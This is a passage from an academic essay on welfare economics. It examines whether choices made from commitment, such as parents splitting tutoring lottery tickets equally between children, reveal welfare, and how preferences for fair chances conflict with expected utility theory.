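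The analyst may also set aside suspect choices before applying P\*. Bernheim thinks the best reason to do so is evidence that the person misunderstood the facts. If the parent chose eight-two after misreading the form, that choice does not count. Bernheim is much more reluctant to discard a choice because the person seems to have given in to temptation. When someone plans one thing and does another, some economists trust the plan because the person made it calmly, while others trust the later choice because the person could then feel what was at stake. Bernheim would keep both and accept an ambiguous result.

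A considered commitment passes this filter easily. The parent knows the facts, has read the form correctly and chooses the equal split every time. A firm principle may pass even more easily than a liking, since people who like something often choose differently when tired or in a hurry.

Whether this is a fault depends on why choices should count at all. One of Bernheim's justifications is that people are usually better off when they get what they would choose, so consistent choice is good evidence of well-being. He grants that one can contrive counterexamples, but the parent's case is an ordinary one. If the aim is to measure how well the parent's life goes, letting the choice through is a fault. His other justification is that people's choices deserve respect because they are theirs. A planner who accepts this should split the lessons equally on the parent's behalf, and the filter has worked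 correctly. But "welfare" then no longer means how well the parent's life goes. An analyst who wants it to mean that could also exclude choices made from commitment, since Bernheim allows other grounds for exclusion, but would need evidence about motives.

Guilt can mislead an analyst in a similar way. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, describe Norma, who has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She always divides it equally because she could not bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing, but she wishes that someone else would decide and give her everything. They write her utility from choosing x out of the set X as

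U(X, x) = u(x) − [the highest v of any option in X − v(x)],

where u(x) is how much she likes the outcome itself and v(x) is how virtuous it is. The term in brackets is her guilt. Suppose that keeping everything has u = 10 and v = 0, and that an equal split has u = 6 and v = 8.

| | Norma's utility if she keeps everything | Norma's utility if they split equally |
|---|---|---|
| Norma can choose either | 10 − 8 = 2 | 6 |
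| Someone else imposes the outcome | 10 | 6 |

When Norma chooses, she always splits the money equally, so P\* ranks the equal split above keeping everything. Yet she would be better off if someone else gave her all of it. Asking whether she wants to hand over the decision doesn't help, because she would feel just as responsible if she handed it over. Her choices show only that u + v is higher for the equal split (14 to 10), which is consistent with many different values of u and v.

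Norma is acting to avoid a bad feeling, not on principle, and would be delighted if someone else were unfair on her behalf. By contrast, a parent who thinks favouritism is wrong might well object if a grandparent insisted on eight lessons for Ann. Both always choose the equal split, so P\* treats them alike.

### Asking people what would make them happier

Researchers can learn more by asking people what they expect from each option. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues did this in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012) with 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 students at Cornell University. They described pairs of options, such as a job that pays $80,000 and allows 7.5 hours of sleep a night and one that pays $140,000 and allows six. Most respondents said which option they would choose and which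 would make them happier or more satisfied with life. The researchers asked some respondents only one of these questions, to check whether asking both affected the answers.

On average, the two answers matched 83 percent of the time. The table gives the mismatches for some of the choices, excluding students who expected to be equally happy either way.

| First option or second option | Respondents | Would choose the first but expect to be happier with the second | Would choose the second but expect to be happier with the first |
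|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | Students | 2% | 3% |
| More sleep or more income | National sample | 1% | 7% |
| More sleep or more income | Students | 1% | 23% |
| Concert or birthday | Students | 7% | 15% |
| Concert or duty | Denver patients | 12% | 7% |
| Following an interest or a practical career | Students | 3% | 35% |

If the mismatches were only slips, they should be about as common in both directions, as they are in the choice between the apple and the orange. In most of the other choices, one direction is clearly more common. Whenever one option offered more money, respondents were more likely to choose it than to expect it to make them happier.

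The students also rated each option on eleven other aspects of life. Their own expected happiness was by far the best predictor of their choices. Happiness alone explained 38 percent of the variation, the other eleven aspects together explained 21 percent, and all twelve explained 41 percent. After happiness, the aspects with the most weight were a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness, and social status. When students explained their mismatches in their own words, many mentioned the happiness of family and friends, or long-term goals such as a successful career. Only 7 percent said such a mismatch had been a mistake.

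These results give Hausman and McPherson some support against Sarch, because people mostly say they would choose what they expect to make them happier. But expected happiness explained the students' choices least well in some of the decisions they had named as important in their lives. The survey also compares choices with people's predictions of their own happiness, which can be wrong.

The 17 percent does not measure how often people act from commitment, because someone who gives up happiness for a sense of purpose may be choosing a better life for themselves, if purpose is part of welfare. The twelve aspects did not include fairness, duty or keeping a promise, so the survey could not measure those motives directly. The results also differed between the two choices that set a concert against "the right thing to do". Among students who would choose against their expected happiness, more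 would go to the birthday than would skip it for the concert, as one would expect if some felt they ought to go. Among Denver patients who would choose against their expected happiness, more would go to the concert than would do their duty.

The size of the gap is also uncertain, partly because all the choices were hypothetical. Asking the same people both questions probably exaggerated the gap. When different people answered each question, the average difference between the share who would choose an option and the share who expected it to make them happier fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points. But using a single pair of options can miss people who would give up happiness if the options were different. When the researchers asked some of the Denver patients to choose between leaving a legacy and earning each of three incomes, 22 percent of those who answered consistently had a mismatch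 at one or more incomes, compared with an average of 12 percent at any one income.

Bernheim and colleagues combined questions of this kind with actual choices to deal with cases like Norma's. In an online experiment with 2,740 people, some participants divided money with another person, and in other rounds a computer chose the division. Participants reported how they expected to feel about each outcome, including guilt, pride and satisfaction with the money. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight people give each feeling, then compared the same division when the participant chose it and when the computer did.

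People were generally better off when the computer chose, and the difference was larger for less equal divisions. An analyst who looked only at choices would therefore overstate how much better the more equal division was for the chooser, and could rank the divisions wrongly. The method depends on people choosing according to how they expect to feel. The researchers checked that their list of feelings covered the ones that mattered in these games. But a parent may split the lessons because favouritism is wrong, without expecting to feel guilty or proud. The method would then give too much weight to the feelings that happened to accompany the equal split, and would count the parent's principle as part of the parent's welfare.

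## Equal care: equal weight, equal results or equal treatment

The parent who buys five piano lessons for each child might explain the purchase by saying "I care about them equally." This could mean at least four things, and the parent would divide the lessons differently depending on which one they meant.

A parent who gives each child's welfare equal weight tries to maximize w₁ + w₂, where w₁ and w₂ stand for how well Ann's and Ben's lives go. A gain of one unit counts the same whichever child gets it, so the parent buys all ten lessons for Ann, who gains far more from each one. A parent who wants equal results buys more lessons for whichever child is behind, to bring both to the same level. A parent who wants equal inputs buys five each, however much either child learns. If the teacher had room for only one pupil, a parent could still give the children equal chances by tossing a coin.

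Welfarism is the view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends only on the welfare of the individuals in it. Equal weight fits this view, and equal results can too if the results are levels of welfare. A welfarist may think two lives at level 5 are better than one at level 9 and one at level 2, even though the total is lower. But a parent who wants the children to earn the same salary is not a welfarist on this point, unless the parent is just using salary as a rough measure of how well their lives go.

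Equal inputs and equal chances concern how the parent treats the children. The children in two families could have equally good lives even though, in one family, the parent secretly spent twice as much on Ann. A welfarist has to say that neither situation is better, while someone committed to equal treatment may say that the secretive parent did something wrong. Welfarists can still recommend equal treatment when it improves people's lives, for instance by preventing jealousy, but they have no reason to recommend it otherwise.

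### Ten tickets for one session

Suppose that a parent has ten lottery tickets for a single tutoring session and divides them between Ann and Ben. The parent then draws one ticket, and the child who holds it gets the session. It would add 12 to Ann's earnings or 4 to Ben's, and Ann already earns 20 more than Ben. If Ann holds a tickets, then

expected gain in total earnings = 12a/10 + 4(10 − a)/10 = 4 + 0.8a

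expected gap in earnings = 20 + 12a/10 − 4(10 − a)/10 = 16 + 1.6a.

| Tickets (Ann/Ben) | Expected gain in total earnings | Expected gap in earnings | Gap in tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/0 | 12 | 32 | 10 |
| 5/5 | 8 | 24 | 0 |
| 0/10 | 4 | 16 | 10 |

A parent who wants the highest total gives Ann every ticket, and one who wants earnings as equal as possible gives them all to Ben. Giving five to each is best only for a parent who wants to treat the children equally, so an observer or algorithm would be mistaken to read that split as a judgement about who would gain more.

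Equal weight leads to 10/0 only if earnings are a fair measure of welfare. Suppose that without the session Ann would earn 25 and Ben 5, and that equal percentage increases in earnings raise welfare equally. The session would raise Ann's earnings by 48 percent or Ben's by 80 percent, so a parent who gives both children's welfare equal weight would give Ben all ten tickets, as would a parent who wanted equal earnings.

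Parents may care about several of these things at once. Berry, Dizon-Ross and Jagnani (2020), in *Not Playing Favorites*, write the parent's utility as

U = λ(E₁ + E₂) − α|E₁ − E₂| − β|x₁ − x₂| + γ(x₁ − x₂),

where E₁ and E₂ are the children's expected earnings and x₁ and x₂ are their inputs, in this case tickets. The weight λ is for the total, α for equal results and β for equal inputs, while γ allows for a favourite child. If β is zero, each further ticket for Ann changes U by the same amount, 0.8λ − 1.6α + 2γ. She should then get all ten tickets if this amount is positive and none if it is negative, and five each is among the best choices only if it is exactly zero. A parent who otherwise cares only about the total (λ = 1, α = γ = 0) gives up 4 in expected earnings by moving from 10/0 to 5/5, and closes a gap of ten tickets. This parent will choose 5/5 if β is more than 0.4.

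### Parents in Malawi

Berry and colleagues offered parents a choice of this kind in December 2017, in 289 households in rural southern Malawi. Each parent had two children in grades 5 to 7. Both children took a maths test and received cash for each point above a threshold. The cash stood in for earnings. Before the test, one child in each family received an hour of tutoring. A lottery chose the child, and the parent set the odds by dividing ten tickets between the two. The parents had already predicted each child's score with and without tutoring. Surveyors used these predictions to show them each child's expected payment, and the total, for every possible split of the tickets.

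Every parent divided the tickets under five payment schemes, knowing that only one scheme, chosen at random, would take effect. In the table, the "weaker" child is the one the parent expected to score lower without tutoring. Amounts are in Malawian kwacha, and an adult in the area earned about 1,400 a day.

| Pay per point (weaker, stronger child) | Lump sum | Tickets go to, for the highest total | Tickets go to, for the most equal results | Parents who chose 5/5 | Average tickets for the weaker child |
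|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | None | Whoever gains more from tutoring | Usually the weaker | 42% | 4.4 |
| 10, 100 | None | Stronger | Weaker | 30% | 3.9 |
| 100, 10 | None | Weaker | Stronger | 42% | 5.5 |
| 10, 10 | 1,000 to the weaker | Whoever gains more from tutoring | Stronger | 36% | 4.7 |
| 100, 10 | 6,000 to the stronger | Weaker | Weaker | 33% | 5.1 |

Across all five schemes, parents gave every ticket to one child in 44 percent of their choices and split the tickets equally in 37 percent. Fifty-eight percent of parents chose the equal split at least once, and 19 percent chose it every time. When the higher rate of pay moved from the stronger child to the weaker one, parents gave the weaker child 1.6 more tickets on average, though nearly all of them would have had to move all ten to get the highest total.

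Parents might also split the tickets evenly as a compromise when a high total and equal results require opposite choices. The last scheme in the table tests this, because almost every parent could achieve both by giving the weaker child every ticket. A third of parents still chose 5/5 under that scheme.

On average, parents gave up roughly 40 percent of the amount at stake, meaning the difference in expected earnings between the best split and the worst. A little under half of this loss came from the 37 percent of choices that were exactly equal, since an even split gives up half of the amount at stake. Much of the rest came from parents who seem to have favoured one child. Under the last scheme, for instance, 24 percent gave every ticket to the stronger child, which made the total lower and the results less equal. Berry and colleagues estimated the weights in a version of their utility function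 and found that the average parent would give up about 1,300 kwacha, or 90 percent of a day's wage, to avoid an unequal split.

Berry and colleagues found no sign that these parents wanted equal results. The clearest test was the lump sum of 1,000 kwacha, which made the weaker child richer without changing what tutoring was worth. A parent who wanted equal earnings would have responded by moving tickets to the stronger child, but on average parents moved them slightly the other way. Few parents seem to have planned to even out the earnings afterwards. In a follow-up survey, 77 percent of the children who had earned anything said they had kept all of it, and 2 percent said their parents had given it to their sibling. Berry and colleagues suggest that parents may have thought it fair for a child to keep what they earned on the test. That could explain why parents accepted unequal test earnings,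 but not how they responded to the lump sum, which no child had earned.

*Not Playing Favorites* (Berry, Dizon-Ross and Jagnani 2025), the published article, adds a second experiment and reaches a more complicated conclusion. In both experiments, parents were willing to give up 15 to 45 percent of their earnings to invest equally in their children, but parents in higher-income countries also wanted equal results. The second experiment was a hypothetical online survey (Berry and Dizon-Ross 2024, a discussion-paper version), so the parents in richer countries may have answered differently because of where they lived or because nothing was at stake.

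### Other reasons for an even split

Mistaken beliefs about which child would benefit more do not easily explain why parents split the tickets evenly. In *Parents' Beliefs about Their Children's Academic Ability*, Dizon-Ross (2019) found that parents in Malawi often misjudge how well their children are doing at school, and that they change what they invest in each child when they get clear information. But a parent who believes one child would gain more from tutoring, even mistakenly, has a reason to give that child every ticket. A parent who does not care about equality could split the tickets only if they thought it made no difference who got the tutoring, and that parent should have stopped splitting them once one child's points were worth ten times as much.

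The lottery also removes the usual reason for a cautious person to spread an investment. Someone who buys shares in two companies is protected if one of them fails, but splitting the tickets gives no such protection, because one child gets the whole hour and the other gets none. Let u₁ be the value the parent places on Ann getting the session, with the uncertainty about her score already taken into account, and u₂ the value of Ben getting it. If Ann holds a share p of the tickets, the parent's expected utility is

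p·u₁ + (1 − p)·u₂,

which is never more than the larger of u₁ and u₂. If u₁ = 9 and u₂ = 7, five each is worth 8 and ten for Ann is worth 9. (A parent who strictly prefers the coin toss therefore violates expected utility theory, at least if nothing matters except who gets the session.)

There is little sign that parents split the tickets out of a confused sense of caution. Those who were less certain of their predictions chose 5/5 no more often than the others, and only two of the 289 said they would have chosen differently if they had known the scores. Parents also understood the tickets. When surveyors asked them to divide ten tickets between a 50-kwacha prize and a 100-kwacha prize for themselves, 97 percent put all ten on the larger prize.

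A wish to avoid quarrels is harder to rule out. Surveyors told the parents that the children would hear only that a lottery had decided who got the tutoring. A parent might still have worried that the children would learn the truth, but an even split would not have removed the most obvious cause of a quarrel, since only one child would get the tutoring.

The surveyors may have influenced the parents' choices. They explained which split would give the highest total, which would make the rewards most equal and which would give the children an equal opportunity, and they watched as the parents chose. Berry and colleagues compared the results with an earlier lottery from Dizon-Ross's study, in which the prize was a secondary-school scholarship and nobody gave parents this explanation. Parents in that lottery had nine tickets, and 75 percent split them as evenly as possible, with five for one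 child and four for the other. Only 12 percent gave all nine to one child. Among the parents who chose the five-four split, four times as many gave the extra ticket to the stronger child as to the weaker one. Most of them apparently cared who won, but were unwilling to favour that child by more than one ticket.

Parents may still have split the tickets equally out of habit. Those who put all ten tickets on the larger cash prize plainly do not split tickets without thinking, but they may have a habit of sharing things equally between their children. The families' spending on education also clustered at exactly equal amounts for the two children. If equal sharing was a habit, many parents kept it up after seeing on a chart how much money it would cost. The habit may have begun as a commitment, or as a rule that the parents learned from their own parents. The experiment cannot show whether parents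 split the tickets on principle or, like Norma, to avoid feeling guilty.

### Equal inputs or equal chances

A child with five of the ten tickets has a 50 percent chance of getting the hour of tutoring, which is half an hour on average. Equal tickets therefore give the children both equal chances and equal expected inputs, so parents' choices in the Malawi experiment cannot show which of these they wanted to equalise. Parents could not equalise the tutoring the children actually received, because one child always got an hour and the other got nothing. Berry and colleagues point out that a parent who cared only about this final distribution would look, in their test, like someone who did not mind inequality at all.

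The working paper says that parents equalise "inputs", while the published article says they equalise "opportunity", which it defines as the investment in each child. Some parents may have been thinking about chances, since the surveyors had told them that five tickets each would give both children "an equal opportunity to get tutoring". Others may have thought only about sharing ten tickets between two children.

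An experiment with tutoring that parents could divide would help distinguish a wish for equal inputs from a wish for equal chances. Suppose a parent can either give each child half an hour or toss a coin for the full hour, and thinks the tutoring would do as much good either way. Both options give the children equal chances, but only the half-hours give them equal inputs, so a parent who insists on the half-hours wants more than equal chances. Berry and colleagues left open whether parents who split the tickets would also want to divide the tutoring. They found that parents who put more value on equal tickets spent more equally on their children's education, but this accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation between parents. Equal spending is also ambiguous evidence, because two children at similar schools may cost about the same whatever their parents prefer.

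### Inputs that parents can divide

In *Parental Investments and Intra-household Inequality in Child Human Capital*, Giannola (2024) used hypothetical scenarios to separate what parents in India believed about the returns to education from how much they minded unequal results. The parents thought an abler child gains more from the same investment, and they chose mainly for efficiency. In an earlier version, Giannola (2022) reports that they thought investment was 12 percent more productive for the abler child and gave that child 10 percent more educational inputs.

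These figures may seem to show parents who were strongly attached to equal inputs and departed from them only a little. But when parents can divide an input, the split that gives the highest total may itself be nearly equal, because each further lesson usually adds less than the one before. Suppose that a child's result rises with the logarithm of the inputs x, and that the parent maximises

1.12 log(x₁) + log(x₂)

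on a fixed budget, with the abler child first. The best division makes 1.12/x₁ equal to 1/x₂, so the abler child gets 12 percent more. A parent who cares nothing for equality could therefore choose almost what Giannola observed. If the returns to education fell more slowly, the same choice could come from a strong preference for equal inputs. In the Malawi lottery, by contrast, a child's tenth ticket adds as much to the chance of tutoring as the first.

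Gehrke and González Amador (2026), in *Labor Market Returns to Education and Intra-family Educational Inequality*, ran an experiment with real stakes in which 246 parents in San Luis Potosí, Mexico, each had nine tokens to divide between two of their children. The tokens bought sessions of a course on artificial intelligence, up to 15 for each child. Parents knew that one child had done better on a test and had a head start in the allocation, but not which child it was, so they could not favour a son or the eldest. They divided the tokens six times, and how much they had to give up to make the children's sessions equal varied between scenarios.

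Gehrke and González Amador describe each parent's attitude to inequality by a number ρ. In a simplified form, if the children get s₁ and s₂ sessions, the parent maximises

V = (½s₁^ρ + ½s₂^ρ)^(1/ρ).

At ρ = 1 only the total matters, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity only the child with fewer sessions matters. Suppose a parent can give one child 12 sessions and the other 2, or give each child 6. A parent with ρ = 1 prefers the unequal split (7 to 6). At ρ = 0.5 the equal split is slightly better (6 to 5.95), and for a parent who looks only at the child with fewer sessions it is much better (6 to 2).

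Gehrke and González Amador classed 10.6 percent of the parents as maximising the total and 12.6 percent as equalising results completely, which in some scenarios meant giving up almost 90 percent of the sessions the family could have had. The other 76.8 percent were in between, with a median ρ of 0.5. Parents might also spread sessions out because they think later sessions are worth less, rather than because they dislike inequality, so the researchers asked them how much they would pay for an extra session when a child already had few or many.

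This can be reconciled with the finding from Malawi that parents did not care about equal results, because the two studies classify teaching differently. Gehrke and González Amador count sessions as results, whereas Berry and colleagues counted tutoring as an input. Most parents would probably also think of a lesson as something they give a child. A parent who wanted each child to have the same amount of teaching could have insisted on equal sessions in Mexico, and could have split the tickets evenly and ignored the lump sum in Malawi.

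## Equal chances and expected utility

Some parents would rather toss a coin to choose between two children than pick one themselves. This seemingly harmless preference conflicts with expected utility theory, which is the prevailing theory of how to pursue one's aims rationally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022).

The theory covers choices between lotteries, meaning options whose outcome depends on chance. If a lottery yields outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂, and so on up to xₖ, its expected utility is

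p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₖu(xₖ),

where u(x) is the utility that the person assigns to x. A rational person, on this theory, chooses the lottery with the highest expected utility.

The gaps between these utilities matter as well as their order, whereas in Afriat's theorem any numbers in the same order would do. If a child is indifferent between a biscuit for certain and an even chance of a cake or nothing, the biscuit's utility must be halfway between the utilities of the cake and of nothing.

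In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that people choose as if they were maximising expected utility whenever their preferences over lotteries meet a few conditions. The most important one here is the independence axiom. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, explain it in terms of mixing. If a person prefers lottery p to lottery q, the preference must stay the same when both are mixed with a third lottery r in the same proportion. In symbols, for any α above 0 and up to 1,

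p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r,

where ≽ means "ranks at least as high as".

Suppose the child prefers cake to a biscuit and has to choose between two coin tosses. Both give an orange on heads. On tails, one gives cake and the other a biscuit. The tosses differ only on tails, so the child should choose the one that offers cake.

### Diamond's objection and Machina's mother

The economist John Harsanyi used expected utility theory in 1955 to defend utilitarianism. As Segal explains in *Randomization and Fairness*, Harsanyi assumed that individuals and society both rank social lotteries by expected utility. He also assumed that society prefers lottery p to lottery q if at least one person does and nobody prefers q to p. Harsanyi showed that, under these assumptions, society must maximise a weighted sum of individuals' expected utilities.

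Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected that this does not allow for giving people a fair chance. Segal illustrates the objection with one kidney and two patients, each of whom has utility 1 with the kidney and 0 without it.

| | First patient gets it | Second patient gets it | A coin toss decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| First patient's expected utility | 1 | 0 | ½ |
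| Second patient's expected utility | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sum is the same in every column, so a utilitarian has no reason to toss the coin. Diamond thought society should prefer the toss.

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina 1989) gives a family version of the problem. A mother has one treat and two children. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but she strictly prefers to decide by flipping a coin.

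Call the children Ann and Ben again. Because the mother is indifferent, "Ann gets the treat" and "Ben gets the treat" must have the same utility, say 1. The coin toss then has expected utility

½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1,

which is no higher than the utility of giving the treat to either child. Other numbers don't help, since the average of two equal numbers is always that same number. No utility function over who gets the treat can therefore rank the toss first.

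The independence axiom leads to the same result without any numbers. The mother is indifferent between giving the treat to Ann and giving it to Ben. Mixing each option half and half with "Ben gets the treat" turns the first into a fair toss between the children and leaves the second as Ben getting the treat for certain. By independence, she must be indifferent between these too.

Harsanyi replied that a lottery does not make the final allocation any more equal, because one person still gets everything and the other nothing. This is true, but the objection is about the chances people had beforehand. Segal finds the same idea in Euripides, where Clytemnestra tells Agamemnon that the Greeks should have drawn lots to decide whose daughter would die.

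### Paying for a fair chance

The mother's coin toss would not by itself refute expected utility theory, because the theory permits any method of choosing if she is indifferent about which child gets the treat. An observer can detect a strict preference for the toss only if she gives something up for it, for instance by accepting a slightly smaller treat.

Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, point to draft lotteries as evidence that people care about fair chances. But a government might hold a draft lottery because it has no reason to prefer one conscript to another, or because a lottery is hard to influence with bribes. Fudenberg and Levine also cite several laboratory experiments, but in many experiments of this kind the chooser is one of the possible recipients, which mixes a concern for fairness with self-interest.

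The parents in Malawi, by contrast, were choosing between two other people, and many split the tickets equally even though this cost the family money.

The earlier scholarship lottery, in which parents had nine tickets, provides another test. Suppose a parent values a scholarship for the stronger child D units more than one for the weaker child. Giving the stronger child five tickets instead of nine lowers that child's chance by 4/9 and the parent's expected utility by 4D/9. A parent who maximises expected utility over who wins will therefore choose this split only if D is zero. Yet most parents chose a five-four split, and they gave the extra ticket to the stronger child much more often than to the weaker one. If D had been zero for all of them, they would have had no reason to favour the stronger child.

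This does not show that they sacrificed much. D may have been small, and some parents may have used school ability only to break a tie. The tutoring experiment is more informative about the size of the sacrifice because its cash payments were known.

### Fudenberg and Levine's impossibility results

Economists have several well-known formulas for how much people care about fairness, but most cover only payments that are certain. Fudenberg and Levine asked what happens when these formulas are also used to rank coin tosses.

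Ex ante fairness concerns people's prospects before an event such as a coin toss, while ex post fairness concerns what they end up with. Suppose a woman dividing money with a stranger would rather have 8 and leave him 5 than have 7 each. Now suppose a coin toss gives her 1,000 and the stranger nothing on heads, and she can choose only what happens on tails. She may well be more generous and choose 7 each, because the stranger does so badly on heads.

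Fudenberg and Levine call this "ex ante fairness for you". They also define a version "for me", in which people take more for themselves on tails if the outcome on heads would be bad enough for them. Independence rules out both. The outcome on heads is the same whatever the woman chooses, so she must choose for tails exactly as she would if there were no coin.

One of the models they examine comes from Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who assume that people dislike having less than others and, to a lesser degree, having more. If the chooser gets m and the other person gets y, the chooser's utility is

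U(m, y) = m − α × (the amount by which y exceeds m) − β × (the amount by which m exceeds y),

where an amount counts as zero if it would be negative. An economist can extend this formula to lotteries by taking the expected value of U, or by working out how much money each person can expect and putting those amounts into U. The results differ sharply. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.6, for example:

| Option | Expected value of U | U of the expected amounts |
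|---|---|---|
| Chooser gets 10, other gets 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Chooser gets 0, other gets 10 | −8 | −8 |
| Coin toss decides which of them gets 10 | −2 | 5 |
| Coin toss decides whether both get 10 or neither does | 5 | 5 |

Under expected utility, a toss between two outcomes can never be better than the better outcome, so the chooser keeps the 10 rather than tossing for it. The other method ranks the toss above keeping the 10, because each person can expect 5. But that method accounts only for ex ante fairness and misses ex post fairness, since it ranks the two tosses equally even though one of them always leaves one person with 10 and the other with nothing.

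Fudenberg and Levine found the same conflict between independence and ex ante fairness in four other models. Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels's model uses a person's share of the total, and Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin's gives extra weight to whoever has least. James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj let the weight on the other person depend on who is ahead. James Andreoni and John Miller use a formula in which each extra unit of money usually adds less utility than the one before. An economist who extends any of these models by expected utility cannot represent a wish to give people fair chances.

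Another of their results concerns people's attitudes to their own risks. Take someone who prefers the toss in which both people win or lose together to the one in which exactly one of them wins. Fudenberg and Levine prove that no transitive preferences can combine this with two other conditions:

- Reversing which of the other person's payments comes with heads and which with tails never changes how the chooser ranks lotteries over their own money.
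- It makes no difference to the chooser which outcome comes with heads and which with tails.

Suppose the other person wins on heads. A chooser who wants them to win or lose together would then prefer winning on heads to winning on tails. Under the first condition, the chooser must still prefer heads when the other person wins on tails. Exactly one of them will then win, so the chooser prefers opposite outcomes to a shared one. This contradicts the original preference, because under the second condition swapping the sides of the coin makes no difference.

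A person can still care about both kinds of fairness. Fudenberg and Levine suggest taking a weighted average of the two columns in the table. With a weight of 0.1 on the expected value of U, the toss for both is worth 5, the toss for one is worth 4.3 and keeping the money is worth 4. But this person violates independence, and an economist can't measure their attitude to their own risks without considering what the other person gets.

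### Redescribing the outcomes

The mother's preference fits expected utility theory if the outcomes include how the treat is allocated as well as who gets it. Suppose "Ann gets it after a fair toss" and "Ben gets it after a fair toss" each have utility 11, while "Ann gets it because her mother picked her" and "Ben gets it because his mother picked him" each have utility 10. The toss then has expected utility 11, so the mother maximizes expected utility by choosing it. A similar redescription accounts for Sen's guest, who refused the last apple but would have taken one of two.

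The new outcomes are slightly odd because their descriptions include the lottery that produced them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes that a person can rank every possible lottery over the outcomes. One such lottery would give a 90 percent chance of "Ann gets it after a fair toss" and a 10 percent chance of "Ben gets it after a fair toss", but a toss that favours Ann nine times out of ten isn't fair.

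A more serious problem is that an observer can make any choice fit the theory by redescribing the outcomes, as with Sen's guest. Suppose a father tosses a coin on weekdays and gives the treat to Ben at weekends. The observer can assign a high utility to "Ben gets it on a Saturday" and conclude that the father maximises expected utility. Baccelli and Mongin quote the psychologist Amos Tversky, who warned that without limits on redescription the theory becomes "empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

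The philosopher John Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. It seems rational to prefer a treat that a child won fairly to one that came from favouritism, so the mother's outcomes count as different. The day of the week normally gives no reason for a preference, so the father's outcomes count as the same.

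Baccelli and Mongin find "rational" ambiguous here. If it means only that the preference fits with the person's other preferences, it excludes very little. If it means that the preference is justified, the observer has to settle a moral question before describing the choice. They also borrow James Dreier's objection that a good reason for a choice may not be the person's own reason. For example, the mother may toss a coin only because she hates making decisions.

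An alternative is to distinguish two outcomes only when the person prefers one to the other. Baccelli and Mongin think this is the best of the existing rules, although observers would often have to ask people what they care about, and people may not recognise the distinctions in a theorist's model. They would allow Broome's rule as a substitute when the reason for the distinction is obvious. But they think neither rule deals with the fact that redescription often saves an axiom only by ensuring that it no longer applies. They want a redescription to come with a developed theory that predicts choices.

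A simple model shows how that could work for the mother. Let a be the value she places on Ann getting the treat, b the value she places on Ben getting it, p Ann's chance and k the cost of giving one child no chance. The mother maximises

pa + (1 − p)b − k|2p − 1|.

If a = 10, b = 9 and k = 2, a fair toss is worth 9.5 and giving Ann the treat outright is worth 8, so she tosses. If b falls to 4, the toss is worth 7, so she gives Ann the treat. In general, she tosses when a and b differ by less than 2k. An observer who estimates k from some of her choices can therefore be wrong about the others.

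The last term can be read as part of the utility of each outcome, if outcomes include how unequal the chances were, or as a departure from expected utility. Both readings lead to the same predictions. The utility function for the Malawi parents has a similar term, β|x₁ − x₂|, for the gap in tickets. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz prefers to keep the expected utility rule and constrain the utility function, though he accepts that defining utility over material goods and changing the rule may be more convenient for some purposes.

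### Theories that drop independence

Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal keep expected utility for individuals but change the rule for society. As Segal explains, they replace independence with a weaker condition. If society is indifferent between two options, it must also be indifferent between a 70:30 lottery over them and a 30:70 lottery. Together with a preference for randomising, this leads to a formula that can include products of people's expected utilities. A simple example is

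W = u₁ + u₂ + u₁u₂.

For the two patients and the kidney, W is 1 if either gets it for certain and 1.25 if they toss a coin.

Edi Karni and Zvi Safra attribute the preference for randomising to individuals instead. In their model, each person has a self-interested ranking, a ranking by fairness and the actual ranking that their choices reveal. Choosing a coin toss can therefore reflect a sense of justice even if the toss does nothing for the chooser's own interests. This idea is close to Sen's complaint that one ranking cannot represent everything people care about.

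Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, suggest that people value chances themselves, and that each further bit of chance adds less value than the one before. A half-chance of a good is then worth more than half as much as the good. For example, if a chance p is worth √p, a fair toss gives each child a chance worth about 0.71, for a total of 1.41, while giving the treat to one child yields a total of 1. Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether to include chances in the description of outcomes or to give up the axiom.

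Critics object that people with such preferences cannot stick to their plans. Suppose the mother tosses the coin and Ann wins. The mother can now hand over the treat or toss again, just as she could before. If she still prefers a toss to a certain winner, she should toss again, and Ann may never get her treat. The critics assume that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Bradley and Stefánsson reject that assumption for people who value chances. The mother can tell Ben that he has already had his chance, and that seems a good reason not to toss again.

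*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) contains a more general defence. If people value prospects for their own sake, not just for their possible outcomes, critics cannot show that such patterns of choice are irrational.

Bradley and Stefánsson's suggestion also affects what we can infer from the toss about the mother's values. If a half-chance is worth more than half a treat to each child, she may be tossing the coin for the children's good. Another mother might think the losing child gains nothing from having had a chance, but toss the coin anyway because she owes both children equal treatment. The two mothers could make the same choices at every price, though only the second acts on a non-welfare commitment.

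## Whether commitments should count as welfare

Suppose an official has to hand out the treat on behalf of the mother who tosses a coin because she owes both children equal treatment. If honouring this commitment is part of her welfare, the official has a reason to toss the coin for her sake. If not, the official might still toss the coin out of respect for her wishes, or because the children deserve a fair chance, but could not claim to be making her better off.

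### What welfarists leave out

Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, quotes Sen's definition of welfarism, which can be written as a formula. If uᵢ(x) is the utility of person i in state x, the goodness of x is

W(x) = F(u₁(x), u₂(x), …, uₙ(x)),

where F increases with each person's utility. For utilitarians, F is the sum. But all welfarists, whatever their F, have to judge two states equally good if each person has the same utility in both.

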